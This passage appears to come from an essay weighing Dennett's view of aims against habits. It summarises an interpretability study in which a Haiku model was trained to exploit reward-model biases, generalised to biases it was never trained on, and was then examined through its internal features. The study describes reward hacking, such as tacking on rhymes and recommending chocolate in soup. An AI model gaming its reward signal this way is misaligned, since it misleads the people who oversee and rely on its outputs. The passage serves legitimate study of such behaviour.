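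Someone who takes Dennett's view can accept all of this and ask whether an aim predicts anything that a list of habits doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues studied a case where it does. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers and may have biases of its own. Researchers gave a version of Haiku documents about these biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit the others too. When asked for a poem, for instance, it usually added a rhyme about having written one, because it had learned from the documents that reward models give such rhymes higher scores. A habit learned from rewarded examples couldn't explain this, since nobody had rewarded the model for adding the rhyme, but an aim of pleasing reward models explains why it exploited both the biases it was trained on and the ones it wasn't.

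The features inside the model partly supported this description. Features for reward-model biases were active whenever the model was answering a user, on any subject. When the team suppressed them, the chance of the extra rhyme fell from about 48 per cent to 12. But the model had also learned that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, and in this case it had been rewarded for acting on what it learned. Asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the apparent aim had some influence. However, most of the support for chocolate came from features active in any recipe and unrelated to reward models, which looks much more like a habit.
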